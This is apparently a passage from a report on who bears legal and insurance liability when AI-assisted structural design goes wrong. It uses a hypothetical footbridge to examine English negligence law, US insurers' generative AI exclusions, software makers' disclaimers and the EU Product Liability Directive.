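The contractor may have promised the client a result when the design firm promised the contractor only to take care. If nobody was careless, the contractor pays the £200,000 and cannot pass the cost on. MTH was exposed to the same problem, since the trial judge had found that its designer was not negligent.

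In 1975 the Court of Appeal explained in *Greaves and Co (Contractors) Ltd v Baynham Meikle and Partners* that the law usually expects only reasonable care and skill from professionals. Lord Denning said, "The surgeon does not warrant that he will cure the patient." But the engineers lost the case because their exchanges with the contractor implied a promise that the warehouse they designed would suit its purpose. A design firm that assures a contractor that its AI produces only code-compliant designs could similarly be held to that promise, even if it used reasonable care.

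A contract's wording can also weaken a promise that looks like a guarantee. Dunne promised Multiplex that the completed works would comply with any performance specification, but "using the standard of skill, care and diligence" set out elsewhere in the contract. A designer could argue that this is only a promise to be careful. The sentence about 20 years at Robin Rigg had no such qualification.

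#### The injured pedestrian

The lack of a contract matters much less when someone is hurt. Fenwick Elliott's *Cleightonhills v Bembridge Marine Ltd & Others* describes the case of a boatyard worker who fell about 3.5 m when the grating of a new platform moved under him. He suffered severe brain injuries, and the boatyard's owner agreed to damages of more than £7 million. The designer and the structural engineer then settled the owner's claims against them for £2 million and £1.8 million.

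The firm that erected the steel, the firm that fabricated it and the draughtsman contested the owner's claims. They accepted that they owed the worker a duty of care, but the judge found that they had not breached it. They might have been expected to notice an obvious error, such as a missing beam, but not to work out the designer's unstated assumptions.

The loose deck is an unstated assumption of this kind. The judge's reasoning would probably protect the workshop that cut the footbridge's beams, but not the checker, because the scope of the duty depends mainly on what each party was hired to do, and questioning assumptions is a central part of a checker's job. Fraser's decision would not protect the checker either, since it was about money a company had lost.

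The contractor might argue in its defence that it had hired a competent design firm. According to CMS's *Contractors’ obligations to identify and warn of deficiencies in design*, the judge in the boatyard case thought that hiring one could sometimes satisfy a contractor's duty to third parties, unless careful supervision would have prevented the injury. A contractor that uses an AI agent instead could hardly rely on this defence, because the agent is not a separate party with its own legal duties and the contractor would itself be the designer.

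The pedestrian can nevertheless be worse off than the client, because a promise of a result normally benefits only the party it was made to. If everyone took reasonable care and the bridge fell anyway, the client could recover its repair costs from the contractor, but the pedestrian's negligence claims would fail. The pedestrian might then sue the software's maker, which raises separate problems.

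#### Would a proper check have found it?

A claimant must prove both that the checker was careless and that a careful check would probably have found the error. An English court normally decides the second point on the balance of probabilities, so the claimant recovers in full if the chance that a careful check would have found the error is above 50%, and otherwise recovers nothing. Checkers are therefore less likely to be liable for missing errors that are hard to find.

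Suppose the contract for the footbridge requires a second language model to review the calculation, and the design firm skips that step. If the second model would also have accepted the fixed deck, the client gets only nominal damages for the breach, like the £10 awarded at Robin Rigg.

In the Court of Appeal, Lord Justice Underhill noted that E.ON could have carried out the missing tests for the trial, so that the court did not have to choose between experts' opinions. Such a test costs much less for a calculation than for a wind turbine foundation. The claimant could give the original package to ten engineers who know nothing about the dispute. If eight of them find the loose deck, it is hard to argue that a careful checker would have missed it.

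### When is relying on AI careless?

English courts compare a designer with an ordinary competent member of the profession, not with its best experts. Designing Buildings' *Liability for building design* traces this standard to *Bolam*, a medical negligence case, and notes that an error of judgement is not necessarily a breach. A wrong AI output in the final design is therefore not proof of negligence, which depends on what a competent engineer would have done with that output.

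A design firm that relied on a language model's unchecked answer would have a weak case for comparing itself to Rambøll, which relied on a published source, J101, that turned out to be wrong. J101 was an international standard that the industry used, whereas IStructE has specifically warned engineers that language models invent formulas. A court could use that guidance as evidence of what competent engineers do.

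The comparison is stronger if the engineer looks up the clause and finds that the model quoted it correctly. If the error is in the code itself, the engineer is in Rambøll's position. But that defence lasts only until the error is made known. After DNV's warning in September 2009, a competent designer should have stopped using the old value of δ. A language model trained on copies of the 2004 code might still output the old value today, and an engineer who accepted it without checking the current edition would have a poor defence.

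The loose deck is different because the right information was in the drawings. A designer who never compared the AI's assumptions with them was probably careless, as they would have been if a graduate had done the calculation. Whether the checker was careless depends more on the evidence. In the Australian surveys, checkers missed about a fifth of the errors after half an hour or more, so missing one does not prove that a check was careless, but spending only three minutes on it might.

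A low fee is unlikely to excuse such a short check. Fraser treated RNP's fee as a reason it owed nothing to *Multiplex*, but he did not decide that a low fee permits a careless check.

#### A 2025 ruling on lawyers

The closest recent ruling on professionals who rely on AI is about lawyers. In June 2025, in *Ayinde v Haringey*, the Divisional Court considered two cases in which lawyers had cited judgments that did not exist. In one, a solicitor had relied on research that the client had done with AI tools, and 18 of the 45 cited cases were fictitious. The court held that lawyers who use AI for research, or rely on someone else's AI research, have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources.

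By analogy, a checking engineer could not escape blame by assuming that the designer had verified the AI's work. The analogy has limits, because the court was concerned with lawyers' duties to the courts and did not decide whether a client could claim damages. A citation is also easy to check, because the judgment either exists or does not. An engineer can look up a clause of a design code in the same way, although the authoritative source may be wrong, as it was at Robin Rigg, but no reference book lists what supports a particular beam.

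#### Could it become careless not to use AI?

Under the *Bolam* standard, an engineer who checks by hand is not negligent for doing so as long as a responsible body of engineers still does the same. The House of Lords set out an exception in another medical case, *Bolitho* (1997), which is that a court may reject a common practice that has no logical basis. An American court did something similar in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). It found tugboats unseaworthy because they had no working radios to receive storm warnings, although few tug owners provided radios at the time.

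The argument for a duty to use AI would depend on costs and results. Suppose an AI review costs £60 per design, including the engineer's time to dismiss false alarms, and finds one additional serious error in every 1,000 designs. If such an error costs £400,000 on average, the review avoids an average loss of £400 per design. If these figures were well established and the tool was widely available, an engineer who skipped the review would struggle to justify that decision.

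Conventional software verifiers, which cost almost nothing to run, are likely to reach that point before language models do. Nobody has yet shown how many additional errors language models find in real calculation packages that a competent engineer has already checked. Until someone does, an engineer who checks the footbridge by hand, starting from the drawings, has little reason to fear a negligence claim for not using AI.

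## Insurance exclusions and product liability: who bears the loss from an AI error

An engineer who is liable for a careless check seldom pays the damages personally. The firm's insurer pays, if the policy covers the mistake. At 100 Bishopsgate, the insolvent checker's £5 million policy was the only money Multiplex still had a chance of reaching. Until recently, business policies rarely mentioned AI, so they covered AI-related losses on the same terms as any others. Lawyers call this "silent AI", and it is ending, according to Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*

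### The exclusions of January 2026

General liability insurance pays when a business's operations injure someone or damage someone's property. Most American insurers base these policies on standard forms from Verisk's Insurance Services Office (ISO). In January 2026 ISO made three optional generative AI exclusions available to insurers. PropertyCasualty360 (2025) reproduces the wording.

| Form | Policy it changes | Cover it removes |
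|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", such as defamation |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Separate cover for products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage |

Under the exclusion, the insurance does not apply to injury or damage "arising out of" generative AI, which ISO defines as a learning system trained on data with the "ability to create content or responses". A language model that writes a beam calculation clearly fits this definition, but a conventional finite-element program does not, because it is not trained on data. An optimiser that uses a trained neural network to predict stresses is a borderline case, since a prediction could be a "response".

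Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, counted 2,369 records of such exclusions in force by August. No admitted (state-licensed) insurer offered a product to replace the lost cover. A coverage lawyer told Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use the exclusion forms.

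These forms change little for a design firm, because an engineer's general liability policy usually excludes professional services already, and a separate professional liability policy covers design errors. Contractors and fabricators are more exposed. If the footbridge's fabricator uses an AI tool that replaces the deck's bolts with sliding clips, and the bridge later injures a pedestrian, the fabricator would normally turn to its general liability insurer. Form CG 40 47 gives that insurer a reason to refuse the claim. The broker Gallagher adds in *What construction companies should know* that such a gap in coverage can also put a contractor in breach of contracts that require insurance, or cause it to lose a bid.

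### Why insurers fear errors that are rare

Lyons explains that AI can turn an isolated mistake into a systemic one. This matters to an insurer even if AI makes no more mistakes than people do.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 engineering firms, and each has a 2% chance per year of a $250,000 claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer expects 20 claims a year, costing $5 million in total. The number will be between 7 and 33 in almost every year.

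Now suppose all the firms use the same AI tool. In a normal year, each firm has only a 1% chance of a claim, but once in a hundred years the tool has a fault that causes a claim at every firm. The average number of claims is

0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 19.9,

which is practically the same as before. But the bad year costs $250 million, fifty times the average. An insurer that charged $6 million a year in premiums would be comfortable in the first situation and possibly bankrupt in the second. Insurers also have hardly any past claims from which to estimate how likely the bad year is.

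### What the insurers of engineers do

The best evidence on engineers' own cover is a 2025 survey of professional liability insurers by three American professional bodies. According to NSPE's *Looking Ahead for 2026 Professional Liability Trends* (2025), most underwriters did not yet use AI as a criterion, but they had begun to ask firms how they supervise and review AI-assisted work, and expected to ask more. Nearly all described the market as stable, competitive and favourable to buyers. That makes it harder for an insurer to impose an exclusion, because the firm can go to another insurer.

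Some insurers exclude AI from professional cover. The law firm Jones Day (2026) describes Berkley's "absolute" exclusion for errors and omissions policies, which removes cover for losses "based on, arising out of, or attributable to" the use of AI. Berkley's definition of AI is wider than ISO's and might include many optimisers, since it covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or recommendations. NSPE's directory lists a Berkley company among its design-professional insurers, but that does not show that the company adds this exclusion to engineers' policies.

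Lucas (2026) reports in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that by November exclusions were spreading through errors and omissions policies as well as general liability policies. Nobody seems to have published a count of these exclusions in engineers' policies. Most likely, a typical engineer's policy in late 2026 still does not mention AI, comes with a growing list of questions, and could gain an exclusion at the next renewal.

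Some UK architects doubted that their professional indemnity insurance would pay for AI-related errors, according to research by their institute, RIBA, which Croft and Benz (2026) report in *RIBA AI Report 2026 charts the growing role of artificial intelligence*. Although 74% of practices used AI, only 19% had a written AI policy. Of the AI users, 40% used it to check compliance with standards and regulations, where an unnoticed error can be expensive.

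A firm's answers to an insurer's questions can matter as much as an exclusion. If a firm states on its application that a licensed engineer checks every AI calculation when nobody does, the insurer may be able to reduce or refuse a claim. A firm should therefore describe the checks it really makes, including how long they take.

### One claim under two policies

Suppose a city in the United States hires a firm to design the footbridge, and the firm's AI agent assumes that the deck restrains the beams. A licensed engineer checks the calculation too quickly and seals it. An inspector notices the loose deck before anyone is hurt, and the city claims the $250,000 cost of strengthening the bridge. Defending the claim costs another $60,000. The firm's policy has a $2 million limit and a $25,000 deductible, which applies to damages and legal costs together.

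| Result | Policy without an AI exclusion | Policy with an exclusion that applies |
|---|---|---|
| The city proves carelessness | Firm pays $25,000, insurer $285,000 | Firm pays $310,000 |
| The claim fails | Firm pays $25,000, insurer $35,000 | Firm pays $60,000 |

The second row matters even to a firm that did nothing wrong, because the firm still pays its own lawyers if the insurer does not have to defend it.

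The exclusion can also hurt the city. If the firm can raise only $150,000 and spends $60,000 of it on lawyers, the city recovers at most $90,000 and bears the remaining $160,000 of its loss. The city probably never saw the exclusion, because clients often receive only a one-page certificate of insurance. A client that allows AI on its project should ask to see the policy's exclusions as well as the certificate.

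#### Would the exclusion apply?

The firm could argue that the loss arose from the engineer's careless check, not from AI. American courts usually interpret exclusions narrowly and make the insurer prove that they apply, but they also often read "arising out of" to require only a loose causal connection. The insurer would have the better argument because the AI agent introduced the false restraint.

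If the engineer had calculated the beam by hand and used AI only to reword the covering letter, the loss would not arise out of AI, but some policy wording might still exclude it. The law firm Haynes Boone quotes a policy that excludes claims "in any way involving any actual or alleged use" of generative AI by the insured. Under that wording, if a client merely alleges in court that the engineer used AI, the insurer could refuse to cover the claim and the firm might be unable to pay, so the client has a reason not to mention AI.

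Nick Studer, who runs the risk business of the insurance broker Marsh, raised a more general objection on an October earnings call. Studer said that where AI is just a new form of an old risk, it will be "impossible to unbundle it from the causal pathways" that lead to a loss. Brokers have an interest in selling broad cover, but the footbridge case supports Studer's point, because the agent, the checker and the signing engineer all contributed to the same wrong number. Marsh's chief executive said on the same call that there had been very few claims so far (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

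#### Two side effects

An AI exclusion discourages good record-keeping, because the prompts and outputs that a firm keeps for its own defence also give the insurer proof that the firm used AI. An engineer whose policy excludes AI has a reason to delete the log and retype the calculation, which makes the checker's job harder.

An exclusion can also remove cover for work the firm has already done. Professional policies normally cover claims made during the policy year, whenever the firm did the work. If the insurer adds an AI exclusion at the 2027 renewal, the firm may lose its cover for a beam it designed with AI in 2025, when its policy did not mention AI. A firm that accepts an exclusion should therefore at least ask the insurer to limit it to work done after the renewal date.

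Exclusions are sometimes negotiable. WBOC's press release *AI-Assisted Design Work and E&O* claims that insurers often soften them for design firms with written verification and sign-off procedures. Promotional material is weak evidence, but the claim is plausible in a market with many competing insurers.

### What the software makers disclaim

A firm without insurance might try to recover the $310,000 from the company whose software made the mistake, but the terms of use make that difficult. The three examples below cover the kinds of software that an AI design agent typically combines or works alongside.

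- Computers and Structures, Inc. makes SAP2000 and ETABS, which the agents of Geng and colleagues operated. Its manuals give no warranty of accuracy. They require a qualified engineer to verify the results independently and take professional responsibility for them.
- Autodesk, which makes Revit, has licensed its programs as tools for trained professionals that do not replace the user's judgement or independent testing.
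- OpenAI's terms for individual customers, in the version of December 2024, make the user responsible for evaluating the output, with human review where appropriate. They limit the company's liability to the last 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater.

For a $20-a-month subscription, OpenAI's liability limit would be $240, or about 0.1% of the cost of strengthening the bridge. Engineering firms usually have business contracts with different terms, which large firms may be able to negotiate. Terms also change, so it makes sense to save the version that applied when the firm did the calculation.

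These disclaimers are partly reasonable. The maker of an analysis program cannot know how the deck panels sit on a particular footbridge, so it cannot promise that the user has entered the right restraint. But the disclaimers also cover faults unrelated to the project, such as the error in a steel section's data that CROSS reported in April.

A disclaimer only binds the customer who accepted it. The pedestrian on the bridge never did.

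### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The directive does not apply in England, so suppose the footbridge is in Bavaria. Suppose also that an AI company sold the design tool in 2027 and the bridge collapses under a pedestrian in 2030.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and settles an old dispute by counting software as a product. The recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain the rules, specify that this includes AI systems and software that runs in the cloud (European Union, *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024). The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026 (9 December in the original text, corrected in May 2026).

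If an engineering tool is a wrapper around another company's language model, the company that sells the tool is the manufacturer. The model's developer can also be liable, as a component maker, if the model caused the defect.

#### What the pedestrian has to show

The pedestrian must prove that the software was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

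The directive makes defects and causation easier to prove. Once the claim is plausible, the court can order the AI company to disclose relevant evidence, such as its test results. If the company fails to do so, the court presumes a defect. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

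The causal link is fairly simple to show for the footbridge, because an engineer can demonstrate that the beam's utilisation without the restraint was 1.62 and that the flange buckled sideways. It is harder to show that one wrong assumption makes the software defective, because all language models sometimes make wrong assumptions.

Under the directive, a company cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to the injured person, so a disclaimer in the maker's terms has no direct effect. But the court considers the product's instructions when it decides how much safety people could expect. A company that clearly told users to verify every restraint can argue that the tool was as safe as the company had promised. The pedestrian can reply that the court must also consider reasonably foreseeable use, and that engineers with too little time will predictably accept the output. The pedestrian's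 argument seems stronger if the company advertises the tool as saving checking time.

The engineer's careless check does not reduce what the AI company owes the pedestrian. If the company pays, national law may let it recover part of the money from the design firm.

The company could also try to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific knowledge at the time. That would be hard if the defect were a language model's false assumption, because engineers and researchers have described such errors for years. Finland does not allow this defence, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

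The directive's recitals exclude information from the definition of a product, so a design code with a wrong formula, like the one behind the Robin Rigg failures, would not count as one. An AI company might also defend itself, then, by arguing that the pedestrian was hurt by the information on a calculation sheet and not by the software. That argument seems weak if the software exists to produce such sheets, but the courts have yet to decide it. It would be weaker still if the company's agent had written the file that controls the workshop's cutting machine, because the directive treats such a file as a product.

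The claim also expires after ten years, generally counted from when the product went on the market. That is a short period for a bridge, which may stand for a century. If this bridge collapsed in 2040, the pedestrian would probably be too late to claim against the AI company.

#### Losses the directive leaves out

Only natural persons can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage.

| Loss | Covered? | Reason |
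|---|---|---|
| The pedestrian's injuries and lost income | Yes | Personal injury and the financial losses that follow from it |
| The pedestrian's bicycle, used for both commuting and work | Yes | The directive covers property in mixed use |
| A delivery company's van under the bridge | No | A company owns it and uses it only for business |
| The road authority's cost of strengthening a bridge that has not collapsed | No | The loss is purely financial, and the authority is not a natural person |
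| The damages that the design firm pays to its client | No | The same two reasons |

The directive excludes these losses because it is meant to protect people, and businesses can protect themselves through contracts and insurance. Most disputes over engineering designs are about these losses. The directive would not have covered the €26.25 million repair at Robin Rigg even if an AI system had designed the foundations. The design firm that pays for the footbridge's repair can likewise claim against the AI company only under their contract, which includes the disclaimer.

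#### Can a design firm become a manufacturer?

The directive does not apply to services as such, so providing a design does not make an engineer a manufacturer. But many firms now build their own AI tools. In *Neue Produkthaftung*, an article for small Austrian businesses, Januschewsky (2026) takes the view that a business does not become the manufacturer of software it uses only internally. That seems right for a firm that uses a chatbot someone else made.

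A firm that writes its own AI tool is at greater risk. The directive's definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who develops a product for their own use, and a product can be "put into service" when a business first uses it commercially. A firm that designs bridges with its own AI agent could therefore be strictly liable to an injured pedestrian, even if its engineers checked the design carefully. It should ask its insurer whether its professional policy covers strict liability, because such policies are mainly meant for negligence.

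#### How far the member states have got

The directive takes effect through national laws, which all 27 member states had to pass by 9 December 2026. By Reed Smith's count in late summer, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, twelve other states had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no known progress.

Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October, and the law was published on 27 October. Austria consulted on a draft until 12 November, but Januschewsky notes that its government had still not put a bill before parliament by 4 December. Several countries are therefore likely to miss the deadline.

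A directive normally cannot create obligations between private parties without a national law to implement it. In a country that is late to pass that law, the pedestrian would have to rely on the old rules, although courts must interpret them in line with the directive as far as they can. An injured person's chances against an AI company may therefore depend for a while on which country the bridge is in.

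The European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), one member of the European Parliament discusses the gaps this left and argues for a new attempt. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the Parliament disagreed in October about reviving such rules.

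### Does the signing engineer carry too much of the blame?

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over the system. A car's crumple zone protects the driver in a crash, but Elish argues that a moral crumple zone protects the technology and the companies behind it, at the expense of the nearest human operator. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. After ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had a few minutes to understand a situation that automation had given them little practice in handling.

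The terms above fit this description quite well. The software makers tell the engineer to verify everything and accept little or no liability to their customers. An insurer with an AI exclusion pays nothing. In the American example, the AI company might pay $240 and the design firm $310,000. The engineer can also lose their licence, which insurance cannot replace.

Defenders of sign-off see the seal as a strength. Lucas (2026), in *AI won't sink A&E firms. Poor governance will*, argues that the seal keeps human accountability at the centre of every design decision, and that firms can use this to win clients. Defenders also point out that the signer can refuse to sign, and that sole responsibility keeps the check from becoming a formality.

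#### The power to refuse

An engineer has more control than the pilots of flight 447 had. The design can wait for a week while the engineer rebuilds the model, calls the fabricator or sends the calculation back. The loose deck was visible in the drawings, and it seems fair to hold someone responsible for missing it if they had those drawings and enough time.

The employer often decides how much time an engineer has for checking. An engineer who gets three and a half minutes per calculation can refuse to sign the first one, but would soon have to refuse nearly all of them. The peer reviewer in Miami knew what he had left out of his review, and his firm certified the bridge anyway. Refusal protects the public only if the engineer is realistically able to refuse, so a licensing board that disciplines a signer should also ask who set the number of checks per day.

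Negligence law somewhat limits a firm's liability for AI errors, because the firm normally pays only if its checks were careless. The firm is most exposed where it has promised a result or its insurer has excluded AI.

#### Undivided responsibility

Good evidence supports the argument that shared responsibility weakens checks. In Kansas City, Miami and Japan, people took someone else's approval as a sign that the work had been done. If engineers could defend themselves by blaming the software, some would check less.

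Holding the engineer liable need not excuse the software maker. Under the EU directive, when several manufacturers are liable for the same damage, each can owe the injured person the full amount. National law could apply the same rule to a careless engineer and the maker of a defective tool. The engineer would still be fully responsible for the check, and the injured person would have a second party to claim from. Making the software maker liable would divide responsibility only if it reduced what the engineer owes.

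AI exclusions may make engineers check somewhat better, because their firms bear the whole loss from a mistake. But they also encourage firms to hide their use of AI, and they leave victims with claims against firms that cannot pay. An insurer that covers AI work and asks how long each check takes probably does more for safety.

#### Who can prevent which error?

It is better to place the loss on whoever could have prevented the error with the least work. Suppose 500 firms use a program with a wrong value for one steel section. If each firm spent half an hour checking the value against the published tables, the total would be 250 hours. The program's maker could check it once, in half an hour, and correct it for everyone. But the engineer can find the loose deck by looking at a drawing, whereas the maker would have to study every customer's project.

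On this view, the signing engineer should answer for the facts of the project, and the AI tool's maker should answer for faults that are the same for every user. Current disclaimers make the engineer responsible for both. The EU directive changes that for injured people, but not for the firm that has to pay for a repair.

Firms can try to close part of this gap when they buy the software. A maker is unlikely to guarantee that its AI agent will understand every drawing, but it could reasonably promise that its section data match the published tables and that it will tell customers about any error within a few days. It can check the data before it sells the program, and it controls how quickly it reports errors.
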